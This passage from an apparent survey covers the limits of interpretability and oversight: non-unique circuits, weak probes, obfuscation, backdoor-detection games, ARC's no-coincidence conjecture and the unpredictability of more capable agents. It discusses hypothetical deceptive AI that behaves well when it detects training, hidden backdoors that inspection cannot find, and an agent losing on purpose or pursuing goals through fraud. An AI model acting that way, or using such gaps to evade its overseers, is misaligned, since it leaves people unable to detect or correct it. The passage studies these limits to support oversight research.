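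These counts somewhat overstate the problem. Six hidden neurons form only 64 subsets, so some of the 85 circuits must use the same neurons and differ only in which connections they keep. XOR also has four input combinations, so an explanation has very little behaviour to match. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly for up to four gates. This is some reason for optimism about language models, which do a huge number of things with the same neurons.

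Increasing a network's size has the opposite effect. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network had more than one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits, and joining any of these to the unmodified earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network. Nobody knows which effect is stronger in a model with billions of weights.

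In these experiments, selecting for sparsity could not narrow the candidates to one explanation, so choosing the simplest doesn't guarantee a unique answer. A stricter standard would require an explanation to account for every internal state of the network and to justify whatever it omits. Overseers can also decide that they don't need a unique explanation, as long as the one they have lets them predict or change the network's behaviour.

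That is reasonable for prediction, but changing behaviour is harder when a network has backup circuits. If several circuits are each sufficient for a dangerous ability, disabling one may leave the others working. To disable them all, an engineer must disable at least one neuron in each, and Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small set of neurons that does this is NP-hard.

### What attributions and probes leave out

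Attribution methods give each input feature a score for its share in the output, instead of identifying circuits. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are complete, meaning their scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. They are also linear, so the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the models' scores. In a 2024 paper in PNAS, Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proved that any method with both properties can fail to beat random guessing on some questions about how a model behaves, as long as the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

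For example, suppose a model has one input x, and its output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. By completeness, the score at x = 1 must be 1, whether the output rises steadily and keeps rising past x = 1, or climbs to 2 at x = 0.9 and is falling when it reaches x = 1. So an applicant can't tell from the score whether a slightly higher x would help. Running the model at x = 1.01 would show this, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model repeatedly once the question is specific enough. Their theorem covers only one kind of summary, and an overseer who can query the model has other options.

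Probes lose information in a similar way. If two internal states are (3, 1) and (3, 5), a probe that reads only the first number gives 3 for both, even though the network may later treat them differently. Mahran, whose partition theory also covers probes, concludes that if a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the network's internal states for them must differ, but if the outputs match, the states may or may not differ. A probe can rule out a difference only if it preserves all the information in the states it reads. A probe that finds no sign of deception is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds some. Even a positive result shows only that the information is present, since later layers may ignore it.

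### How short an explanation can be

A counting argument shows that almost all functions have no short explanation. A Boolean function of 20 yes-or-no inputs assigns 0 or 1 to each of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 input combinations, so its full table takes 1,048,576 bits, and there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Fewer than 2^1,048,566 descriptions are more than ten bits shorter than the table, and each describes at most one function. So in any language fixed in advance, fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its table.

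An explanation that may contain errors can be shorter. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) aims to bound the trade-off between an explanation's fidelity and its complexity. It uses algorithmic information theory, which measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. For Boolean functions of 20 bits, a counting argument shows how much length is saved. A description that may be wrong on a fraction e of the inputs can stand for every function that differs from it on at most that fraction, so the length that most functions need falls to about (1 − H(e)) × 2²⁰ bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

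If 1% errors are allowed, the required length is still about 964,000 bits. It falls to about 557,000 bits at 10% and 198,000 at 25%. At 50% it is almost nothing, because either "always yes" or "always no" is right at least half the time.

None of this applies directly to a trained network, because its weights already describe what it computes. A network with 20 inputs and 1,000 weights of 16 bits takes about 16,000 bits to write down, plus a little for its layout, so it must compute one of the rare functions with a short description. The same counting shows that most strings of 16,000 bits have no much shorter description either, but training does not choose weights at random. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which researchers removed large parts of trained networks with little loss of performance, which suggests that much of the 16,000 bits is redundant. Counting arguments can't determine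 how much redundancy a particular network has.

Length is also a poor measure of how useful an explanation is. A few lines of code and a random seed can generate an untrained network with a billion weights. They describe the network exactly, but a reader learns almost nothing from them about how it will respond to a given input.

### Yampolskiy's unexplainability and incomprehensibility

Yampolskiy has made two stronger claims about advanced AI. The first, unexplainability, is that some of its decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that no human could fully understand a completely accurate explanation of some decisions. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey table lists both claims as unproved. Both arguments equate explanation with proof, and each also relies on at least one limit, such as unprovable truths or proofs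 too long for people to check.

Unprovability is weak support for a claim about single decisions, because a proof always exists. When a network with fixed weights produces an output, the record of its arithmetic proves that it produces that output for that input. This proof is long, since a model with 33 billion weights performs roughly 66 billion operations for each token. The argument would therefore have to rely on proofs being too long for people to survey, and the table lists unsurveyability as unproved too.

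How much an explanation has to cover also matters. Under Barceló and colleagues' definition, every decision has a sufficient reason no longer than its input, because the complete input always determines the output. This explanation is often useless, but it is exact and anyone can read it. Yampolskiy's claims are more plausible if an explanation must also cover why the network computes what it does, though proving them would then require defining a satisfactory "why". Brcic and Yampolskiy list one version of incomprehensibility, from another source, as proved, but it defines comprehension as producing proofs and winning "halting games", which is very different from understanding a model well enough to oversee it.

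### Cleaner neurons than expected

The hardness theorems would matter less if trained networks had a simple structure. Adolfi and colleagues considered this possible in 2025 but thought the evidence was against it. Many researchers at the time believed that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons, a problem called superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional models, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts before studying them.

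In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of this tangle was an illusion. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to find the original examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Other neurons' roles expand step by step. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

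Cammarata's estimates come from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B and count a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied an older model with weaker tools. The new figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

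Better-controlled evidence followed in November in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of a gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases (the program is called John the Ripper). They also found that a fact is usually spread over many neurons, but that these generally represent related concepts.

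In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate enough to make predictions. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among most of the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated roles.

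That second result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. Allowing the same 2.9% increase in loss, the share of neurons a model needs for each token falls with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed grows about twentyfold, so an explanation of a single token has more parts in a larger model.

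Even if every neuron is clean, the length of a full explanation is still a problem. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. At ten words per pole, describing what they all do would take 33 million words, without explaining how they interact. The 2 to 4% that Cammarata does not yet understand would amount to roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles, more than enough to hide a password. An overseer who wants to rule out a rare behaviour needs to understand them too.

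Some questions about a network remain hard even when every neuron has a clear meaning. In Soltanalian's network for 3-SAT, each unit has an obvious job, such as registering that a particular literal is true, and a person could label all 32 units of the eight-clause version in a few minutes. But deciding whether a large network of this type ever exceeds its threshold is NP-hard, because the difficulty comes from how the units combine. The neuron findings improve the vocabulary for explanations and weaken the case that networks are unreadable, but they provide much less evidence about how hard it is to find the smallest circuit or to prove that a behaviour never occurs.

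Outside reactions were mixed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still know very little about the algorithms those neurons form together.

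Partial understanding is already enough for some oversight tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in modified models and steer a model about as well as trained methods do. But neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to understand networks completely, has shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. The team now prioritises monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

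## Whether every unusual behaviour has a short explanation

Reading a network's weights is useful only if they reveal something that running the network does not. Cryptographers have studied the same problem for ordinary programs since at least 2001, partly because companies would like to sell software that customers can run but not reverse-engineer. Their results limit what an overseer can gain from full access. By contrast, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, conjectures that if a circuit does something extremely unlikely, there is a reason for it that is short enough to check.

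### What code reveals beyond answers

An obfuscator is a program that rewrites code so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. With an ideal obfuscator, people could learn nothing quickly from the rewritten code that they couldn't also learn by running it and seeing its outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator achieves this for every program.

The argument relies on the fact that one program can take another's code as input. Suppose a "lock" outputs a secret message when it receives the right password and outputs 0 otherwise. A "tester" takes any piece of code, runs it on that password and reports whether the message comes out. Anyone who has the lock's code, however scrambled, can run the tester on it and confirm that it outputs the message. Someone who can only send queries to the two programs can't tell the lock from a program that always outputs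 0, unless they guess the password.

For some functions, full access to the code provably reveals more than any feasible number of queries, however the code has been obfuscated. This is only slightly encouraging for interpretability, because the functions in the proof are artificial and the theorem doesn't show that code reveals what an overseer wants to know.

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires only that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient procedure can tell their obfuscated versions apart. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan) illustrates this with two programs that compute x² − y². One squares both numbers and subtracts, while the other multiplies x + y by x − y. After obfuscation, nobody can efficiently tell which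 one they have.

This directly limits mechanistic interpretability. The XOR networks in the previous section allowed two incompatible accounts of their inner workings, but an auditor could at least look for further evidence. With an obfuscated network, no efficient method can recover which algorithm the original used. Under cryptographic assumptions, some networks also contain behaviour that no efficient inspection can find. This worst-case result rules out an efficient inspector that works on every network, but it does not show how often training produces such networks.

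### The assumptions behind obfuscation

For years nobody knew whether iO was possible. According to a survey by Jain, Lin and Sahai, earlier attempts relied on new assumptions, many of which turned out to be false. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied at length. It needed four of them, and a later version needs three:

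- Learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, someone publishes many linear equations about a secret list of numbers, a few of which are wrong, and the solver must recover the secret. Without the errors, school algebra is enough.
- A certain problem about elliptic curves, the decisional linear problem, is hard.
- Some very simple functions stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

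In 2024 Ragavan and colleagues replaced the third assumption with a second variant of learning parity with noise.

All of these assumptions are unproven, and all would fail if P = NP. The refutation of ETH does not contradict them, because they require only that attacks take more than 2^(k^ε) steps for some small ε, where k is the size of the secret, and the new 3-SAT algorithms are much slower than that. But ETH had also withstood more than 25 years of study, so a long history is now less reassuring. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve assumption, and Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) call the existence of quantum-resistant iO the main open problem in the area.

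Obfuscation of this kind is also far from practical. PSE's *Machina iO*, a project to build a usable version, lists obfuscating functions with 64-bit inputs among its goals for 2026 and puts its roadmap at 10% complete. An overseer is unlikely to encounter a large network obfuscated this way. A more realistic worry is that training produces weights that are just as hard to read, for reasons less clear-cut than deliberate obfuscation.

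### Checking one input at the moment of use

An overseer who can't certify a whole network might still be able to judge each input just before the network acts on it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier task as a game between an attacker and a defender. A backdoor here is a change to a function that alters its output on a particular input, called the trigger, and almost nowhere else.

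The attacker first chooses a population of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class. The trigger is then drawn at random from that population. Next, the attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of the population. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which. The defender has full access to the function. The trigger must be random, because otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of f and f* and no defence would work.

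For a defender with unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension. This measures the class's flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label with 0s and 1s in every possible way. Agarwal's threshold systems have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single input either label but can never output 1 on the smaller of two inputs and 0 on the larger. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension.

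The defender wins by relearning the function. It runs the given function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, and a learning algorithm uses the outputs to predict the output on the suspicious input. Because f and f* so rarely differ, each batch has at most a one in five chance of containing an input on which they do. The defender repeats this with fresh batches, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the result differs from the function's output. With a VC dimension of 100 and ε at one in a million, each batch has about 200,000 inputs and the defender errs at most about 0.15% of the time. If ε is instead one in a thousand, each batch has only 200 inputs, too few for the proof to give any guarantee.

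Rare misbehaviour is therefore easier to catch as it happens, although harder to find by testing. But the VC dimension of a ReLU network grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights, ε must be far below one in a billion. The general strategy also takes exponential time.

Efficient defenders do well on some classes of functions and badly on others. Under PAC learning, the standard model of learnability, a class is learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, find an approximately correct function from random examples. The defender can use such an algorithm in the strategy above. Some classes are easy to defend even though they are hard to learn.

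| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? | Can an efficient algorithm learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any efficiently learnable class | Yes | Yes |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, uniformly random inputs | Yes, in the time of one evaluation | Unknown from random examples alone |
| Certain collections of random functions | Yes | No |
| Boolean circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | Open | No, if a problem related to RSA is hard |
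| All Boolean circuits of polynomial size | No, if iO and one-way functions exist | No, under the same assumptions |

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert.

The defence for decision trees only requires counting the questions on an input's path through the tree. In a tree with at most 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a given leaf at depth 31 with probability 2⁻³¹, so all the leaves deeper than 30 together receive fewer than one input in a million. If f and f* disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every input that follows the same two paths. When both paths have at most 30 questions, such inputs make up at least 2⁻⁶⁰ of the population. So if ε is smaller than that, at least one path has more than 30 questions. It is almost certainly the path in f*, because the attacker chose f before the trigger was picked at random. The defender can therefore flag any input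 that ends deeper than 30.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it uses how the function computes its answer and never runs the function on other inputs. They want mechanistic defences for networks because they see backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly otherwise. Relearning the function is less attractive in that case, since ordinary learning produced the deceptive system. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed, because the trigger in the game is chosen at random, while nothing similar restricts when a deceptive system misbehaves. But an AI developer can watch the whole training process, while the defender in the game sees only the finished function.

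### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Mechanistic defences need something in the network to detect. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, written by Eric Neyman in 2025, discusses whether there always is something. It concerns a conjecture that ARC formulated two years earlier, which builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect someone to find out why.

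The conjecture concerns reversible circuits that act on strings of 3n bits. Each gate takes three bits and permutes their eight possible combinations, so the whole circuit permutes the 3n-bit strings, and no two inputs share an output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 5, the strings have 15 bits, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them end in five zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 32 chance of producing an output that also ends in five zeros. We would expect 32 such cases, and the chance of having none is about e⁻³², or roughly one in 10¹⁴. In general, the chance of having none is about e^(−2ⁿ).

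Some circuits have property P all the same. A circuit that flips every bit turns five final zeros into five final ones, and anyone who sees this knows why P holds. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has a reason that a program can check. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time verifier that takes a circuit and a piece of advice and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, it accepts some piece of advice of polynomial length.
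- For 99% of random reversible circuits, it accepts no advice at all.

The n = 5 case is too small to be a real test, since a verifier can try all 1,024 inputs. There are also so many circuits of that size that some will have property P by luck. The random circuits Neyman suggests have n² layers of n gates. For n = 20, there are fewer than 2²³²⁰⁰⁰ such circuits, and each has a chance of about 2⁻¹⁵¹³⁰⁰⁰ of having P, so none should have it by luck alone.

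These estimates treat random circuits as random shuffles. Gowers conjectured that no efficient observer can tell deep random circuits from true random shuffles, but the conjecture is still open. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) points out that a proof would imply P ≠ NP.

### Why 99% and not 100%

If the verifier had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every "no" answer to an NP problem would then have a short certificate too. Most complexity theorists, including those at ARC, think this is false. The 99% version lets the verifier also accept circuits that might have P because of some visible structure.

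Suppose a circuit for n = 5 leaves the first five bits unchanged and scrambles the other ten. The first five bits no longer matter, so only 32 different cases remain, each with a 1 in 32 chance of a hit. The expected number of hits falls from 32 to 1, and the chance of none rises to about 36%. The verifier can accept such a circuit based on this observation, without determining whether P holds.

The advice is therefore a heuristic explanation, an argument that makes a fact unsurprising without proving it. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, has a heuristic explanation that mathematicians find convincing. A large even number can be split into two smaller numbers in so many ways that, if primes are spread out more or less at random, at least one split almost certainly consists of two primes.

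### What the conjecture would mean for oversight

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) write in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that if the conjecture is true, this is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure and that interpretability is therefore feasible. If it is false, they write, inscrutable circuits may be common, and overseers should expect to find them inside AI models. Neyman writes that a refutation might lead ARC to change its research direction.

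Dunbar and Aaronson also take a step towards a version for neural networks, which needs random networks that behave like random functions. Ordinary ReLU networks don't, because a deep random one gives nearly the same output for every input. Two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one further random layer, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1 with depth. Subtracting a constant of about 0.4 from each unit's output, so that it averages zero, makes the correlation shrink towards 0 instead. They also propose a rare property for these networks, which is that no input in a chosen set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. Their results concern untrained networks that are extremely wide for their depth.

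The conjecture can hold even for obfuscated circuits, which limits how much its truth would help. Suppose someone obfuscates a circuit that has property P for a simple reason. The original circuit, that reason and a record of the obfuscator's random choices form a short explanation of why the obfuscated circuit has P, because a verifier can rerun the obfuscator and check that it produces the same circuit. But an overseer who has only the obfuscated circuit may have no efficient way to find that explanation.

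Even if someone finds an explanation, it may be useless to a human reader. ARC expects explanations of neural networks to be about as large as the networks and perhaps as incomprehensible, and wants algorithms to use them. The conjecture could be true without people understanding networks any better than they do now.

### Arguments for and against

The main argument in favour is that mathematicians have usually found reasons for apparent coincidences. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman adds that when ARC randomly picked small reversible circuits with property P, the reason they had it was immediately obvious. This is encouraging, but it is evidence only about typical cases, and the conjecture covers every circuit with the property. Jacob Hilton reports that ARC proved a similar principle for graphs with far too many triangles, though for a relatively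 uninteresting reason.

Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to the same discussion. One critic cites Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility, the idea that most facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running them. The critic adds that, by a theorem of Gödel's, some true statements have only extremely long proofs. Hilton replies that the principle doesn't apply to ordinary facts. Ten bits can specify any of about a thousand programs. If each has a 1% chance of doing something odd, about ten will do it by chance, which needs no explanation. Property P is different because chance alone shouldn't produce even one case.

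This reply answers Wolfram's examples better than it answers the underlying doubt. The calculation shows that a circuit with property P is not a random shuffle, but it doesn't show that what makes the circuit special can be described in a polynomial-length message that a fast program can check. The conjecture is that it can, and only intuition and small cases support it.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation. There may never be a proof. Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't rule out a circuit that has property P by luck. A refutation would have to be indirect, because a proof that every circuit in some family has property P could itself serve as the advice for those circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture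 implies much stronger versions of itself, so refuting one of those would also count against the original.

### From existence to search

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to a more practical version. *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random tests using the same amount of computation. The algorithm has to work from the network's structure and may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

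For example, suppose that a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If its structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, while observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But the conditions may not be independent. If one hidden trigger sets off all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times greater. ARC argues that such a link must have a cause in the network, and that a complete explanation would include it. The method still depends, then, on the no-coincidence principle.

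One variant of the principle requires that a second algorithm be able to build the explanation as it watches the network train, using compute proportional to that used for training. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer presents this as the way to deal with obfuscation, since analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. Because the method needs access to training, it would help a model's developer but not someone who downloads the weights from a stranger.

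ARC has methods that beat random testing on networks with random weights, and partial results for two-layer networks where only the second layer is trained. But Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of the central task, which is to identify structure and use it.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raised a different objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Some things a network has learned are brute facts, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". If researchers may assume such facts without explaining them, they might also assume that the model behaves well whenever anyone checks. ARC replied in 2026 that an explanation may assume only facts about the data, and must account for everything the network computes from them. That makes the goal clearer but more ambitious.

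In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. This work also depends on finding those explanations being tractable for neural networks, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

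## Predicting a system that computes more than its predictor

An overseer who can forecast what a system will do next can manage without an explanation of it. But according to several arguments, such forecasts must fail when the system computes more than its predictor.

### The contrarian program

Suppose a program has to press one of two buttons, left or right. It first reads a prediction of which button it will press, and then it presses the other one. Any prediction it reads will be wrong, even if the predictor has unlimited computing power, understands the program perfectly, and can work out how it will respond to either prediction.

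The contrarian program can defeat a predictor only if it learns the final prediction before it acts. If the predictor shows the program the word "left" but seals the word "right" in an envelope, the program goes right and the sealed prediction is correct. The program therefore needs to see the real prediction or have enough time and memory to run a copy of the predictor. If the predictor takes a million steps and the program has to act within a thousand, the program can't learn the prediction in time.

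A predictor can sometimes succeed by forecasting a probability instead of a definite action. If the program reads the forecast probability p that it will press left, and then presses left with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 1/2 is correct. But if it presses right whenever p is at least 1/2 and left otherwise, every forecast differs from the true probability by at least 1/2.

Most things that react to forecasts don't make every forecast false. Suppose some drivers avoid roads that are forecast to be busy, so that the number of cars on a road is 10,000 minus a quarter of the number forecast. A forecast of 8,000 then comes true. A prediction can therefore allow for the effect of its own announcement. Some earlier writers denied this, but *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) points out that adaptive control theory, a branch of engineering,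 refutes them.

### Decisions that take time to foresee

Pérez-Acle's program that defies its gatekeeper before a deadline is a contrarian program. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a general result of this kind, the time hierarchy theorem. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) uses their method to study whether anyone can predict a decision faster than the decider reaches it.

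Lloyd numbers all possible deciders, which are programs that answer yes or no, and gives each a limit of T steps, after which silence counts as "no". Their answers form an infinite table, which might begin like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Contrarian | no | yes | no |

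The contrarian reverses the answers in bold, so it differs from every decider on at least one problem. The list contains every program that finishes within T steps, so the contrarian can't be one of them. This means no predictor can work out every entry in the table within T steps, because the contrarian could then run that predictor, reverse its answer and finish just as fast.

In its usual form, the theorem covers any reasonable time limit T that depends on the length of the input. For each T, there is a yes-or-no problem that some program solves in about T · log T steps, but no program solves it in substantially fewer than T steps. If T is n³ for an input of n bits, these figures are about 30 billion and 1 billion steps for a 1,000-bit input, ignoring constant factors. The theorem requires no unproven assumption, unlike most of the bounds on verifying networks.

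The theorem guarantees only that every substantially faster program gets some of the answers wrong. Lloyd's conclusion that predicting people's decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them does not follow from this. Håstad (1997), in *On Average Time Hierarchies*, comes closer to supporting it, with an explicit problem on which every Turing machine needs close to the full time for most inputs. But that problem was specially designed, and other slow programs can be easy to predict. For example, a program that counts to a billion and then answers "yes" takes a long time to run, but anyone who reads its code can predict the answer at once.

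An overseer who has full access to the system and knows the input can predict even the hard decisions by first running a copy with the same random seed. The theorem therefore matters mainly to overseers who have much less computing power or time than the system.

### Foreseeing the moves of a smarter agent

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with artificially enhanced intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write such a story. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, where Yudkowsky developed the idea, illustrates the difficulty of predicting a more capable system using Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers built a better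 player than themselves, so they could not predict exactly what it would do.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. A person who could predict them could make the same decisions, and so would be just as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

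The proof applies only to unaided people who predict every decision. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue can predict all its moves by running the copy. The person and the copy together play as well as Deep Blue, which is consistent with the argument, but an overseer can use such tools. The proof also doesn't rule out predicting most decisions. In speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models, a small model guesses the next few tokens of a larger one, which then checks them all at once. This saves time only because many of the guesses are right, and the wrong ones may be about the decisions that matter most.

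A system doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to be unpredictable, and greater intelligence doesn't always make it so. In a simple, closed game such as tic-tac-toe, people already know the best moves, so a superintelligence can't surprise them with better ones. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system less capable than people overall can still surprise them, because it searches options they find hard to handle. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can beat chance, so the proof shows only that a weaker player can't match all of a stronger player's moves without help, which is true almost by definition.

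### Results without moves

Chess players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from their past results. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. For a gap of 400 points, this is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. An observer can therefore expect the stronger player to score about 91 points over 100 games without predicting any individual moves.

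*Vingean uncertainty* shows that forecasting a player's individual moves may help little in forecasting the result. Suppose you give each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a probability of 5%, and another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something you missed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. An agent that builds a smarter successor must also rely on expected results, because it has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

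The Elo forecast depends on knowing that both players want to win. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stronger player is losing on purpose. Its expected score falls from 0.91 to 0.9 × 0.91, or about 0.82. If the rating gap grows to 800 points, the expected score of a player trying to win rises to 0.99, but the overall forecast rises only to 0.89, and no amount of skill can raise it above 0.90. If the overseer has completely misjudged an agent's goal, greater skill makes the forecast worse.

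Knowing an agent's goal also helps to predict only the outcomes that the goal specifies. If an overseer knows that a capable agent wants to raise a company's profits, they can expect profits to rise, but they can't tell whether the agent will raise them through better products or fraud. Yampolskiy similarly argues that there are infinitely many ways to reach a desired result and that most of them are unsafe.

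An agent's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how much past behaviour reveals about what an agent will do in a new setting. They assume the agent maximises a known utility and has learned the true effects of its actions in the old setting. In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, to make as many patients as possible recover. Two fifths of the patients have good blood pressure, and for them A always works and B works half the time.

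Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure good. Nobody has seen how the three fifths whose blood pressure wasn't already good would respond to A or B with good blood pressure. A could work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and B for 20% to 80%. The AI might therefore believe that A is up to 80 percentage points better than B or up to 40 points worse, so an observer can't tell which it will choose. If 90% of patients had already had good blood pressure, A would work for at least 90% and B for at most 55%, and the observer could predict that the AI would choose A.

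Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in this way. Their theorem covers only observers who rely on behaviour, but an overseer with full access might also find evidence of the agent's beliefs in its weights.

### Players who try to predict each other

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, is about two equally capable players who repeatedly play matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and A wins if the coins match, while B wins if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, both players can toss their coins, and each can correctly predict that the other's chance of showing heads is one half. Foster and Young change the prizes to snacks, and neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each one.

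Suppose A predicts that B will probably show tails. A wants to match, so A shows tails for certain. If B is also good at predicting, B expects this and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if they randomise, but a perfectly rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected value. Only finitely many histories of play are possible by any given round, so there are only finitely many forecasts a player might hold. The players' tastes can take any value in a continuous range, so the probability that any of these forecasts produces an exact tie is zero.

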